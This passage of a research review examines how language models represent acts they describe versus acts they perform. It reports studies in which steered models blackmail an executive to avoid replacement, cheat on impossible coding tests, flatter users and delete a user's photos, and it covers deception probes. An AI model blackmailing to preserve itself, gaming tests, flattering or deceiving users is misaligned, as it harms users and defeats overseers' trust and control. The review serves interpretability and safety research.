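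However, the 35 vectors aren't independent. The emotion vectors vary most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, so this one direction may account for much of the result. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of the residual stream, and it applied to the words of the activity itself. Adding the "hostile" vector to "format data into tables" might change how the model interprets the activity as well as how it rates it. The model also only picks a letter to choose between two activities, and does neither of them.

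### Blackmail and cheating

The next experiments involve more consequential acts. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at an invented company. Alex reads that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognizes that it is being tested and never blackmails Kyle. In the other experiment, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. One task, for example, requires a function to sum 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. The model can say that it can't pass the tests, or it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

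Here the steering strength was only 5% of the typical length of the residual stream.

| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the 22% as a rate across several scenarios, but the paper gives it for this one. Changing "desperate" from −10% to +10% raised cheating from about 5% to about 70% across seven impossible coding tasks. The same change in "calm" reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

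Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so pleasantness can't explain the blackmail results. Other vectors also had fairly specific effects. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then contained few moral reservations.

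The blackmail experiment may show only that directions taken from stories work in another story, which would hardly be surprising. The scenario has a villain, a secret and a deadline minutes away, and the model plays somebody called Alex. If the early version of Sonnet treated this as fiction, steering towards desperation just made a character more desperate. This objection applies much less to the coding tasks, which have no plot and in which the model writes code that software actually runs. In one run with "desperate" added, the model cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so it did not need to write like a desperate character to behave like one.

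Steering with emotion vectors also affected *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one example, a user claimed their paintings predicted the future and said they were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and confirmation bias. With the "loving" vector added at 10% strength, it told the user to paint with intention and called the paintings a gift. In the wider test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

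In the two-by-two design, these results show that $\delta_D$, the shift measured in the described row, has effects in the performed row. They don't show that $v$, the additional shift when the model carries out the act itself, is small or absent. Measuring $v$ would take a second set of vectors, from the model's own calm and desperate behavior.

### Whose emotion is it?

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector is active when Kyle begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. It is active again when the model, as Alex, works out that only seven minutes remain and decides to threaten Kyle. The same vector therefore tracks first Kyle's emotion, as the text describes it, and then the state the model acts from.

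Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors more specific to the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, with a separately chosen emotion for each. From these they calculated four sets of vectors, covering the human's and the AI's emotions during the human's turns and during the AI's turns. The two sets for the speaker's emotions closely resembled each other. The two sets for the listener's emotions also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the speaker's. The original story vectors were closer to the speaker's vectors than to the listener's.

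Both kinds have nearly the same internal geometry, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy, so CKA could easily miss the difference between them. The pattern barely changed when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and none specifically for itself.

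However, all of these dialogues are scripts in which the AI's turns describe an assistant with emotions, and the model isn't answering anyone. So if the model has an additional representation that marks its own actions, that representation might not appear in them. The researchers also say they can't rule out Assistant-specific representations that they failed to find.

They also did not find a lasting emotional state for any character. They trained a classifier to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues where a speaker had a stated emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. It was right 76% of the time when the speaker hid the emotion and 39% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training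 dialogues.

The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current and next few words. If Claude writes a story, they may follow the character's emotions and then return to Claude's at the end, according to Anthropic. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but a "sad" vector need not stay active that long. The model can still behave consistently over a conversation, because attention lets it use earlier text to reactivate the same vector. In sentences about two people with different emotions, a later mention of either person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion.

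"The model's own" desperation therefore means only that a general-purpose vector is active while the model is producing its own turn, where the vector can affect what the model does. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison fits the steering results, but an actor also has emotions between performances, and nobody has found an equivalent in the model.

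The story vectors apply to anyone, but training as an assistant may make the Assistant's reactions especially likely to activate them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, uses the *Jacobian lens*, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The paper applies it in the middle of the cheerful message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol. Before assistant training, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels". Afterwards it showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", which fit the Assistant's coming reaction rather than the user's mood, even though the user's message had not yet ended.

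### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation that does depend on whose state it represents. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories were about pain, including injury, grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and five were controls, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. In 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, then removed the controls' main directions of variation. They measured activations along the resulting direction in 420 short conversations, just before the model replied.

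The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average over these conversations. The second row comes from 60 further messages.

| What the user does | Pain direction | Fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| Insults, threatens, pressures or rejects the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| Praises, comforts or reassures the model | −0.03 | −0.65 |
| Makes ordinary conversation or requests | −0.35 | −0.74 |
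| Describes their own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |

In all 25 models, the pain score was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering, by an average of 1.03. Of all 21 categories, the score was lowest for users in physical pain, for example with a kidney stone, and was below the score for people asking factual questions. The fear score, by contrast, was higher when the user suffered.

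Vocabulary is the most obvious alternative explanation, so Tagliabue and colleagues built the same direction from four sets of *word embeddings*, which give each word a fixed vector whatever its context. These directions distinguished painful sentences from controls fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. But their gaps between harm to the model and user suffering ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, so word statistics alone don't explain the gap in language models.

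Grammar is another possible explanation, because the hostile messages are about "you" and the suffering users write about "I". The kind messages in the table are also about "you", but they scored 0.46 lower than the hostile ones, so the second person alone isn't enough. Something about addressing the model personally may still account for part of the 0.78 rise from ordinary to hostile messages, since kind messages scored 0.32 higher than ordinary ones, about two fifths of that rise.

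A third control reused the hostile words but had users aim them at themselves, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain score lost about half of its rise above neutral conversations. So the target matters, but about half the effect remained when nobody was attacking the model. (Self-hatred is also a kind of suffering, which should lower the score, so the words themselves may contribute more than half.)

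Even if the direction depends on who the target is, it may not be specific to the model. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles and measured where the *user* was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98. The gap also remained when they gave the models other identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, although they could not tell how fully the models adopted them. The direction may represent the situation of whoever speaks next, much as one set of emotion vectors represents the current speaker's emotions. Swapping the roles also doesn't remove the difference in subject between the hostile conversations and those about grief and illness.

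The test closest to a comparison with described events presented each message as a line one character says to another in the user's book. The gap fell to 0.55 but remained in all 25 models, so reading about an insult activates some of the same pattern as receiving one.

The pain direction has large effects on behaviour, but they are harder to interpret than those of the emotion vectors. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop routinely denying that it has internal states, then had it choose between pairs of buttons. In 83% of trials with the pain direction added, the model chose to delete the user's poems and the photos of their children rather than turn on a desk lamp. It made the same choice in 10% of trials with a sadness direction, 8% with random directions and none without steering.

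But the model may not have preferred the deletion. The researchers also asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, the model always named a different button for each question. With steering, it named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The direction seems to draw the model towards the harmful option whichever question is asked. A reversed question would also be a good test of the emotion study's preference result. If that result reflects a preference, adding "blissful" to an activity should make the model less likely to name it as the one it would rather avoid.

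There is also little sign that the pain direction drives such behaviour without steering. In conversations where a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed the unsteered model, it never chose the button that deleted the photos in 560 choices. Removing the direction left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models, though the replies had shown little distress to begin with. There is better evidence for the "desperate" vector, which was more active, even before steering, on the versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail, though there were only six versions.

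### Training on descriptions and training on conduct

Steering lasts only as long as researchers keep adding the vector. Training can create a more permanent link between describing an act and performing it, so that learning either one can affect the other.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken Out of Context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. Although the training text had no examples of Pangolin's answers, the models could reply in German when prompted to act as Pangolin. This worked only when the training data included many rewordings of each description, and it worked better in larger models. Cocola, McKinney and colleagues (2026) reported in *Story Imprinting* that assistants take on traits of human characters they resemble.

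In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices or to write insecure code, using no text that described these habits. The models could then describe the habits themselves; for example, one that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure.

A simple mechanism could explain some of these results. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such cases fine-tuning essentially adds a constant vector to the model's activations. Training on risky choices would then amount to permanent steering towards risk. The vector would affect both the model's choices and its description of them, so the description would be accurate without the model observing its own conduct. This explanation works less well for Pangolin, because the model has to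 answer in German under one name and do something else under another.

The workspace paper looks more directly at what descriptions do inside a model. It examines several saved copies of a model that first learned from invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. It applies the Jacobian lens to the word "I" at the start of each copy's replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the results after training on the documents alone, before the model had received any reward for cheating, and reinforcement learning made them more common. They were essentially absent in a comparison model that had neither kind of training.

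Descriptions of cheating can change the activations with which a model starts its own work, but the lens can't show whether the work changes too. The comparison model also wasn't trained on any invented documents, so it would help to have a second one trained on the same number of invented documents about honest programming.

### Training on what the model would say

In a final experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a model only on what it would say about its conduct, then checked what it did. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on them, and stopped it at a random point. In some cases the model had already done something undesirable, and in others it was in a position to. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

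To produce the answers, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to write a few paragraphs applying them to the task. They deleted the principles from the final training examples and trained the model only on these reflections. None of the training rewarded better work on the tasks. They call this *counterfactual reflection training* because the model learns what it would say if someone interrupted it.

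Afterwards, the model behaved better on tasks where nobody interrupted it. During these tasks, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity", although no question had prompted them. When the researchers removed the directions corresponding to these words from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared.

The proposed explanation is that a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to put things into words. Training it to talk about honesty at a certain point in a task would make its representation of "honest" active at that point, which would influence what it does next even if it writes nothing about honesty. The removal experiment supports this, because removing the directions should not have undone an improvement that came from an unrelated side effect of training. The evidence would be weaker if removing the same directions worsened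 the original model's behavior just as much, since the directions would then matter for good conduct in general and not specifically for the improvement.

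## How a model marks text as its own

A lie or a tool call counts as the model's act only if the model wrote it, so a model that represents performing an act differently from describing one probably needs some way to tell its own text from text written by others. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors track the emotions of whoever is speaking, and they found none that apply only to the model.

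"Own" can mean that the conversation labels the text as the Assistant's, or that the model generated it. In normal use both are true, but researchers can separate them by putting somebody else's words in the Assistant's turn, or the model's words in the user's. The texts in these experiments are mostly ordinary descriptions and answers, with no lies or deleted files. In the two-by-two design, they provide evidence about $u$, the offset common to all of the model's own statements, but little evidence about $v$, the extra shift when the model carries out an act.

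Li and colleagues compare the problem to one that animals solve. When a cricket sings, its nervous system sends out a signal along with the command to sing, and that signal suppresses the cricket's response to its own chirps. A language model has no such signal. As it writes, it can draw on activations from the tokens it wrote earlier, but those activations would be the same if someone else had supplied the same words in the same context. The model has to infer that text is its own from the role label, the wording, or how well the text fits what came before.

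### The same text in three roles

Li and colleagues tested the role label by writing 150 neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries, and placing each in an Assistant message, a User message and a System message (which normally holds the developer's instructions). The models had not written any of the descriptions, so the experiment measures how a model treats the role that a conversation assigns to a text, regardless of who wrote it.

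In their decomposition, $h \approx c + \mathbf{1}[\text{own role}]\,u + \varepsilon$, the content $c$ is the same in all three versions. If the own-role offset $u$ is large compared with the remainder $\varepsilon$, the User and System versions should have similar activations and the Assistant version should stand apart. Li and colleagues measured this with a ratio of distances,

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

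where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the User and System versions of a text, and so on. If those two are 1 apart and each is 2 away from the Assistant version, $R_A$ is 0.5. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as carrying the mark, which they call a *self-index*, if $R_A$ was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the 75 descriptions they had set aside for testing. A model had a self-index if any layer after the first third of its depth carried the mark.

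Of 25 open models, 13 had an internal marker for their own text. In Qwen3.8-27B, the marker was present in all 64 layers. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message, and counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for the others. The seven models that met this threshold were all among the 13 with the marker. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be 0.004.

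That bar for recognition is low. gpt-oss-120b labelled 97% of Assistant messages as its own and none of the others, but EXAONE-4.0.1-32B qualified by labelling 17% of Assistant messages and 5% of the others as its own. The seven also include two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3.8 models, so they are not really seven independent cases, and the 0.004 figure overstates the evidence. The pattern held in a second test with a more natural conversation, in which a user asked for the description. Five of 17 models recognised their messages there, and all five had the mark.

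The mark affects a model's predictions even when nobody asks about authorship. Moving a description into the Assistant's turn typically changed the predictions for its next words about five times as much as moving it between the User and System messages in the models that recognised their messages, and about half as much in the 12 models without the mark. The mark also lasts through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the Assistant version and the others was 99% as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the User and System versions halved.

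### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions at each layer along which the Assistant and User versions differ most. They removed the mark by taking the components along these directions from the User version and copying them into the Assistant version. Copying in the other direction installed it. If $x$ is the original activation, $y$ is the activation for the same text in the other role, and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions, the edited activation is

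$$x' = x + (yB - xB)B^\top$$

The table shows how often models answered "you" before and after these edits. The figures after the edits are approximate because they are calculated from the share of the gap between the two roles that each edit closed.

| Model | Assistant message | Mark removed | User message | Mark installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 3% | 0% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 1% | 0% | 69% |
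| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 1% | 0% | 46% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 7% | 5% | 25% |

Removal worked everywhere, but installation usually worked only partly. Random directions changed the answers by at most 15 points. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not caused general damage.

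These directions might only affect how a model answers the question "who wrote this?", so Li and colleagues also had the models play a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The game includes a message like "I'm the setter for this game". If this is an Assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it is a User message, the model should guess. To play the right role, the model has to identify who wrote the message without being asked.

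MiMo and EXAONE acted as the setter in nearly every trial game regardless of who made the announcement, so the researchers excluded them. The other four models played correctly without edits, but the edits had uneven effects. Removing the mark turned gpt-oss-120b from setter into guesser in all 100 games. It had no effect when Qwen3.8-27B did not reason. When Qwen did reason, removing the mark reduced its share of games as setter by 41 percentage points under one system prompt, but by 4 points when the prompt had one more sentence. No edit had the opposite of the predicted effect. The mark therefore influences the role a model plays, but models probably have other ways to tell which player is which. One may be the role label, which the edits did not change.

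### How much of the mark is formatting?

The three versions of a message often differ by more than a role name. Each model has a *chat template*, a fixed format for conversations, which may add other markers to Assistant messages. The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier Assistant message. When Li and colleagues left the block out, the model without reasoning identified 10% of its messages as its own instead of 79%, and only 9 of its 64 layers still carried the mark. With reasoning, it still identified 63%. Hiding the extra tokens had less effect on the gpt-oss models, where the share fell from 97% to 94% in the larger model and from 77% to 61% in the smaller one.

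All seven models that recognised their messages in the main test have templates that add something to Assistant messages. Of the 12 models without a mark, at least seven have templates that add nothing. Two of these, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues conjecture that the newer model acquired its mark from reinforcement learning as an agent, where it helps to keep its own records separate from everything else. The empty block is a simpler explanation, given the result of leaving it out.

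Extra formatting can't explain every case. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the mark without it. Gemma-4-31B's template adds no extra formatting either, and Gemma recognised its messages in the more natural conversation. A role name is also only a formatting cue, so a model that identifies its messages by an empty block has still identified them. But a mark that largely disappears along with a few formatting tokens is not much like a memory of having written something.

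The style of a text can also override its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that text in the style of an assistant still registers internally as 85–98% assistant text when tags label it as tool output. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions, so their results don't show how strong the mark would be if the label and the style conflicted.

### "My colour" in Othello

A model can also have a first-person code that doesn't refer to the model. The classic example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the move sequences of Othello games, in which two players place black and white discs on a board and turn over each other's discs. The model learned only to predict legal moves, and nobody gave it the board or the rules. Earlier researchers could read each disc's colour from the model's activations with a nonlinear probe, but linear probes did badly.

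Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right for at most 75% of squares, while probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", defined from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, were right for more than 99%. If $b$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and $t$ is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, the model represents something like the product $bt$. This product changes sign with every move even when the disc stays the same colour, so no single linear probe can recover $b$ from it.

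The model also uses this code to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs from "yours" to "mine" by adding the corresponding direction to the activations, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

OthelloGPT predicts the moves of both players and isn't on either side, so "mine" means only "belonging to whoever moves next". *Slot Machines* (2026) describes something similar in a language model. One part of its activations holds things mentioned earlier by whichever role is currently speaking, user or assistant, and neither role has a separate part of its own. The emotion vectors have the same structure.

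Li and colleagues' mark differs from these codes in one respect. Every message comes from its current speaker, so a code for "the current speaker's words" would be equally active in all three versions of a description and wouldn't set the Assistant version apart. However, it was always the Assistant that answered the question about authorship, so "the Assistant's message" and "a message from whoever speaks next" had the same answer. It would help to have a model write the *user's* next turn and see whose messages it claims there. (Even then, the mark wouldn't settle what "I" refers to, which Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, altered separately by training models to identify with their weights or their goals, for example.)

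### Text the model generated itself

G. and Lindsey varied the real author. They compared *on-policy* text, which a model generated itself, with text from other models, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions as it read each one. *Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty about the next token,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.)

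Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. A model has an entropy of 0.02 nats when it gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another the rest. Comparing chat replies with web text exaggerates the effect of authorship, because the two also differ in format and subject.

A fairer test used five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, and then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Unusually predictable answers from one model can't explain this, because every model would then have had its lowest entropy on that model's answers. The effect persisted when all five models played pirates or scientists.

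For the chat version of Llama, an answer had lower entropy if it was in the Assistant's turn, and also if that version had written it. The pretrained version showed no difference in entropy between the chat version's answers and other answers, and formatting affected it only modestly.

The advantage for a model's own text was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depended on training. In OLMo-3 32B, the pretrained model had no advantage even on text it had generated itself. After learning to imitate sample answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text in the Assistant's turn, but higher entropy elsewhere. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the advantage to the user's turn and to text without any chat format, and reinforcement learning increased it.

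The first two of these stages are *off-policy*, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of answers rather than from what it generates as it trains. Training the model on its own outputs wasn't necessary, though we might have expected it to be, given G. and Lindsey's idea that a model acquires a sense of acting because its outputs become its later inputs. They suggest that the important feature may instead be how developers select the answers, or that developers train only on the Assistant's turns.

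### Surprise lowers and raises confidence

Part of the effect has a fairly simple mechanism. The *surprise* of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, appended tokens that ranged from expected to surprising, and measured how the entropy changed from $H$ before the token to $H'$ after it. The result was roughly

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

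If a model samples normally from its predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages to zero. A token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the pretrained and chat models. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply. If $\beta$ were −0.2, entropy would fall by a fifth after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

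G. and Lindsey also found directions in the activations that track surprise. Unlike the directions for entropy itself, these affect the output, and steering along them raised or lowered its entropy. A model's own replies contain few words that surprise it, so its output entropy stays low, while an unusual word from another author raises it. This can happen without the model representing who the author is.

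The strongly negative $\beta$ is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it only at the first token of 20 replies, and the rest of a sentence often becomes easier to predict after any ordinary opening. The value might reflect how replies begin more than the chat format in general.

The directions are nearly perpendicular for a model's own text and for other text. To find them, G. and Lindsey sorted activations by surprise, entropy and related quantities, and averaged those with similar values. This gave a curve through activation space for each quantity. They first compared the pretrained model reading web text with the chat model reading its own replies. They then kept the chat model and the format fixed, changed only whether the replies were its own or Qwen-2.5-3B's, and got much the same result.

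Noise can make directions look perpendicular when they aren't, but it is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the cosines were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities when the pretrained and chat versions of Llama read the same web text. However, Qwen-2.5-3B is much smaller than Llama, so its replies probably differ in quality as well as authorship. It is also unclear whether the curves keep their shape. The paper's main text gives CKA values of 0.2–0.5, while an appendix gives at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at one layer. CKA ignores rotation, so the higher values would mean that the curves rotated but kept their shape, while the lower values would mean that their shape changed.

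When researchers compare described and performed acts, a probe for uncertainty trained on other people's text could fail on the model's own text, even though the model represents uncertainty in both.

### Noticing a prefill

A model's text can also be off-policy because it doesn't fit what the model was about to write. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the chat version chose the same food much more consistently than the pretrained version, which suggests that it had settled on a topic before writing its first word. They then prefilled its reply with "Haggis is", which Llama itself had written in response to "Describe haggis" but which didn't suit this request.

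The paper contradicts itself about the chat model's entropy. According to the main text, entropy was higher when the prefill followed "Describe haggis", where it belonged. According to the caption of the results graph, entropy was higher after "Think of a food", in every domain. The abstract matches the caption, so the main text is probably wrong. If so, the model is less certain after words that it wrote but wouldn't have written at that point.

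Llama could also report a prefill when asked. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance that somebody else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked for a verdict at the end. For each token, a transformer stores *keys and values*, the vectors that attention uses when processing later tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey used a form of patching: they replaced the keys and values for the user's request with those from a different request and left the reply unchanged.

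The researchers prefilled a reply about haggis to "Think of a food", then patched in the request "Describe haggis". In five domains where the model had reliably detected prefills, its probability of reporting one fell from 0.56–0.99 to 0.16 for chemical elements and to less than 0.01 for the other four. They also tested the reverse, where the model chose its own topic without a prefill and they patched in a specific request. This made the model report a prefill in all eight domains, for at least one choice of when to begin the patch.

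The patch worked even when it began after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it, so the model seems to compare the request with the reply only when it has to give a verdict. This comparison doesn't use the representations of surprise and entropy. When the researchers applied only the part of the patch in those directions, nothing changed, and the rest of the patch had the full effect.

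G. and Lindsey interpret the stored vectors as the model's intention. But the vectors also contain the request, and a simpler account needs nothing else. If the patch makes the conversation look as if the user had asked about haggis, a reply about pizza is suspicious and a reply about haggis isn't, whatever the model had planned. A better test would patch between two runs with the same open request in which the model had been about to choose different foods. (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes that models compare what they wrote with earlier intentions, based on experiments that alter the activations directly.)

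### Acting, or reading familiar text?

G. and Lindsey take these results to show that the model shifts from simulating characters to enacting one, and that it recognises when it is acting. A less ambitious reading is that training makes the Assistant's usual words and format familiar, and that models are confident on familiar text. This reading fits well with the success of off-policy training and with the fact that the surprise mechanism is already present in the pretrained model.

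In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. Llama claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85–0.88. G. reports that Llama distinguishes its own text very accurately from text by people and other models, but it claimed summaries by its pretrained version about as confidently as its own. It also claimed 89% of the summaries it had written while playing a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written while playing a pirate. Llama seems to respond more to whether the Assistant might write a text than to whether Llama wrote it.

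When Llama answered as one of the characters, its judgments were lopsided. As a pirate it claimed 97% of a dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it claimed only 30% of the pirate's. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{character}}(\text{text})$$

the amount by which the character was more certain about the text than the Assistant would have been. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and none worked as well overall. Even a model playing a dragon seems to use the Assistant as its point of comparison. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found a related difference with sparse autoencoder features. Four role-played characters kept a large core of features associated with the Assistant, whereas stories did not.

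Familiarity alone can't fully explain how a model recognizes its own text. Llama has very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it doesn't identify them as its own. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that activations clearly separated models' own summaries from human ones, even when the text's likelihood did little to distinguish them. Ministral-3-8B-Instruct generally assigned higher likelihood to the human summaries than to its own.

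Steering gives mixed evidence that Llama recognises its own text by how familiar each word is. When G. steered Llama's activations towards low entropy, it labelled nearly every summary as its own, including those written by people. But the effect came from the tokens before the summary. Steering only those tokens raised the share of human summaries it labelled as its own from 16% to 71%, while steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made it label its own text as not its own. If recognition depended simply on the familiarity of each word, steering the summary's tokens should have had the largest effect.

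The evidence therefore suggests that a model recognises Assistant-like text from several cues, and that familiarity is an important one. It doesn't show that the model also has a sense of acting. No experiment could find such a sense independent of the text, because the same text produces the same activations whoever supplies it. It is still unclear whether a model uses these cues as an agent would, for instance by standing by its own commitments and correcting other people's mistakes.

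Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide some behavioural evidence in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They prefilled replies with trivial preferences that the model didn't normally express, such as for blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these prefills, depending on the method, with no false alarms. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the prefill. Reporting a prefill and abandoning it seem to depend on different cues, since an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models reported the prefill, and an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it.

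This would matter most for agents, because their own tool calls are mixed with tool results, documents and messages from other people. Neither Li and colleagues nor G. and Lindsey tested agents. Wang and colleagues asked models about transcripts of coding agents but couldn't examine activations. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding transcripts from others fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Whether models can recognise their own text at all is still disputed, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which cites both above-chance results and a consistent failure across ten models.

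Some of the apparent recognition in the coding transcripts came from irrelevant cues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to identify a transcript as their own if the agent had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered that almost none of the transcripts were its own, even for most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its answer.

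## Lying described, recited and performed

Researchers have compared describing an act with performing it more directly for lying than for any other act. A model can lie with words alone, so the same false sentence can appear in a story, a translation or an answer to a user. Developers also want a probe that detects lies, and most studies in this section aimed to build or test one.

Suppose again that a shipment contains 40 boxes. The claim that it contains 60 can come up in at least five ways.

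| Case | Example | Who makes the false claim | Who could be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about a lie | A user's story has Maya tell a customer "60" | Maya | A character |
| Reciting or translating | The model puts Maya's line into Spanish | Maya | A character |
| Playing a liar | The model plays Maya and says "60" to the customer | The model, as Maya | A character |
| Open falsehood | The model says "60" in a game of "wrong answers only" | The model | Nobody |
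| Deceiving a user | A user needs the number, and the model says "60" | The model | The user |

The model performs a lie only when it deceives the user. When it translates a lie, plays a character who lies or says something openly false as a joke, it performs a different act and at most describes a lie. These cases are useful controls because each shares something with deception. The translation contains the false sentence, the role-play also has a speaker with a motive to lie, and in the joke the model contradicts its own information. A representation specific to deceiving people should be absent from all three.

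### Probes trained on pretended dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the Instructed-Pairs set, they told the model to be either honest or deceptive and gave it a factual statement without its last five tokens. "The Mona Lisa is a famous", for example, could still end truthfully or falsely. The truncated statement is the same under both instructions, so only the instruction can make the activations differ. For another set, Roleplaying, the model played characters with a reason to lie, such as an athlete hiding an ankle injury from a coach.

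Neither set contains a lie to a user, yet probes trained on contrasting instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside their training data. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play the game of that name, in which hidden impostors kill their crewmates and then have to persuade the others that they are innocent. Probes trained on prompts to "pretend you're dishonest" detected the lies in the game with an AUROC above 0.95.

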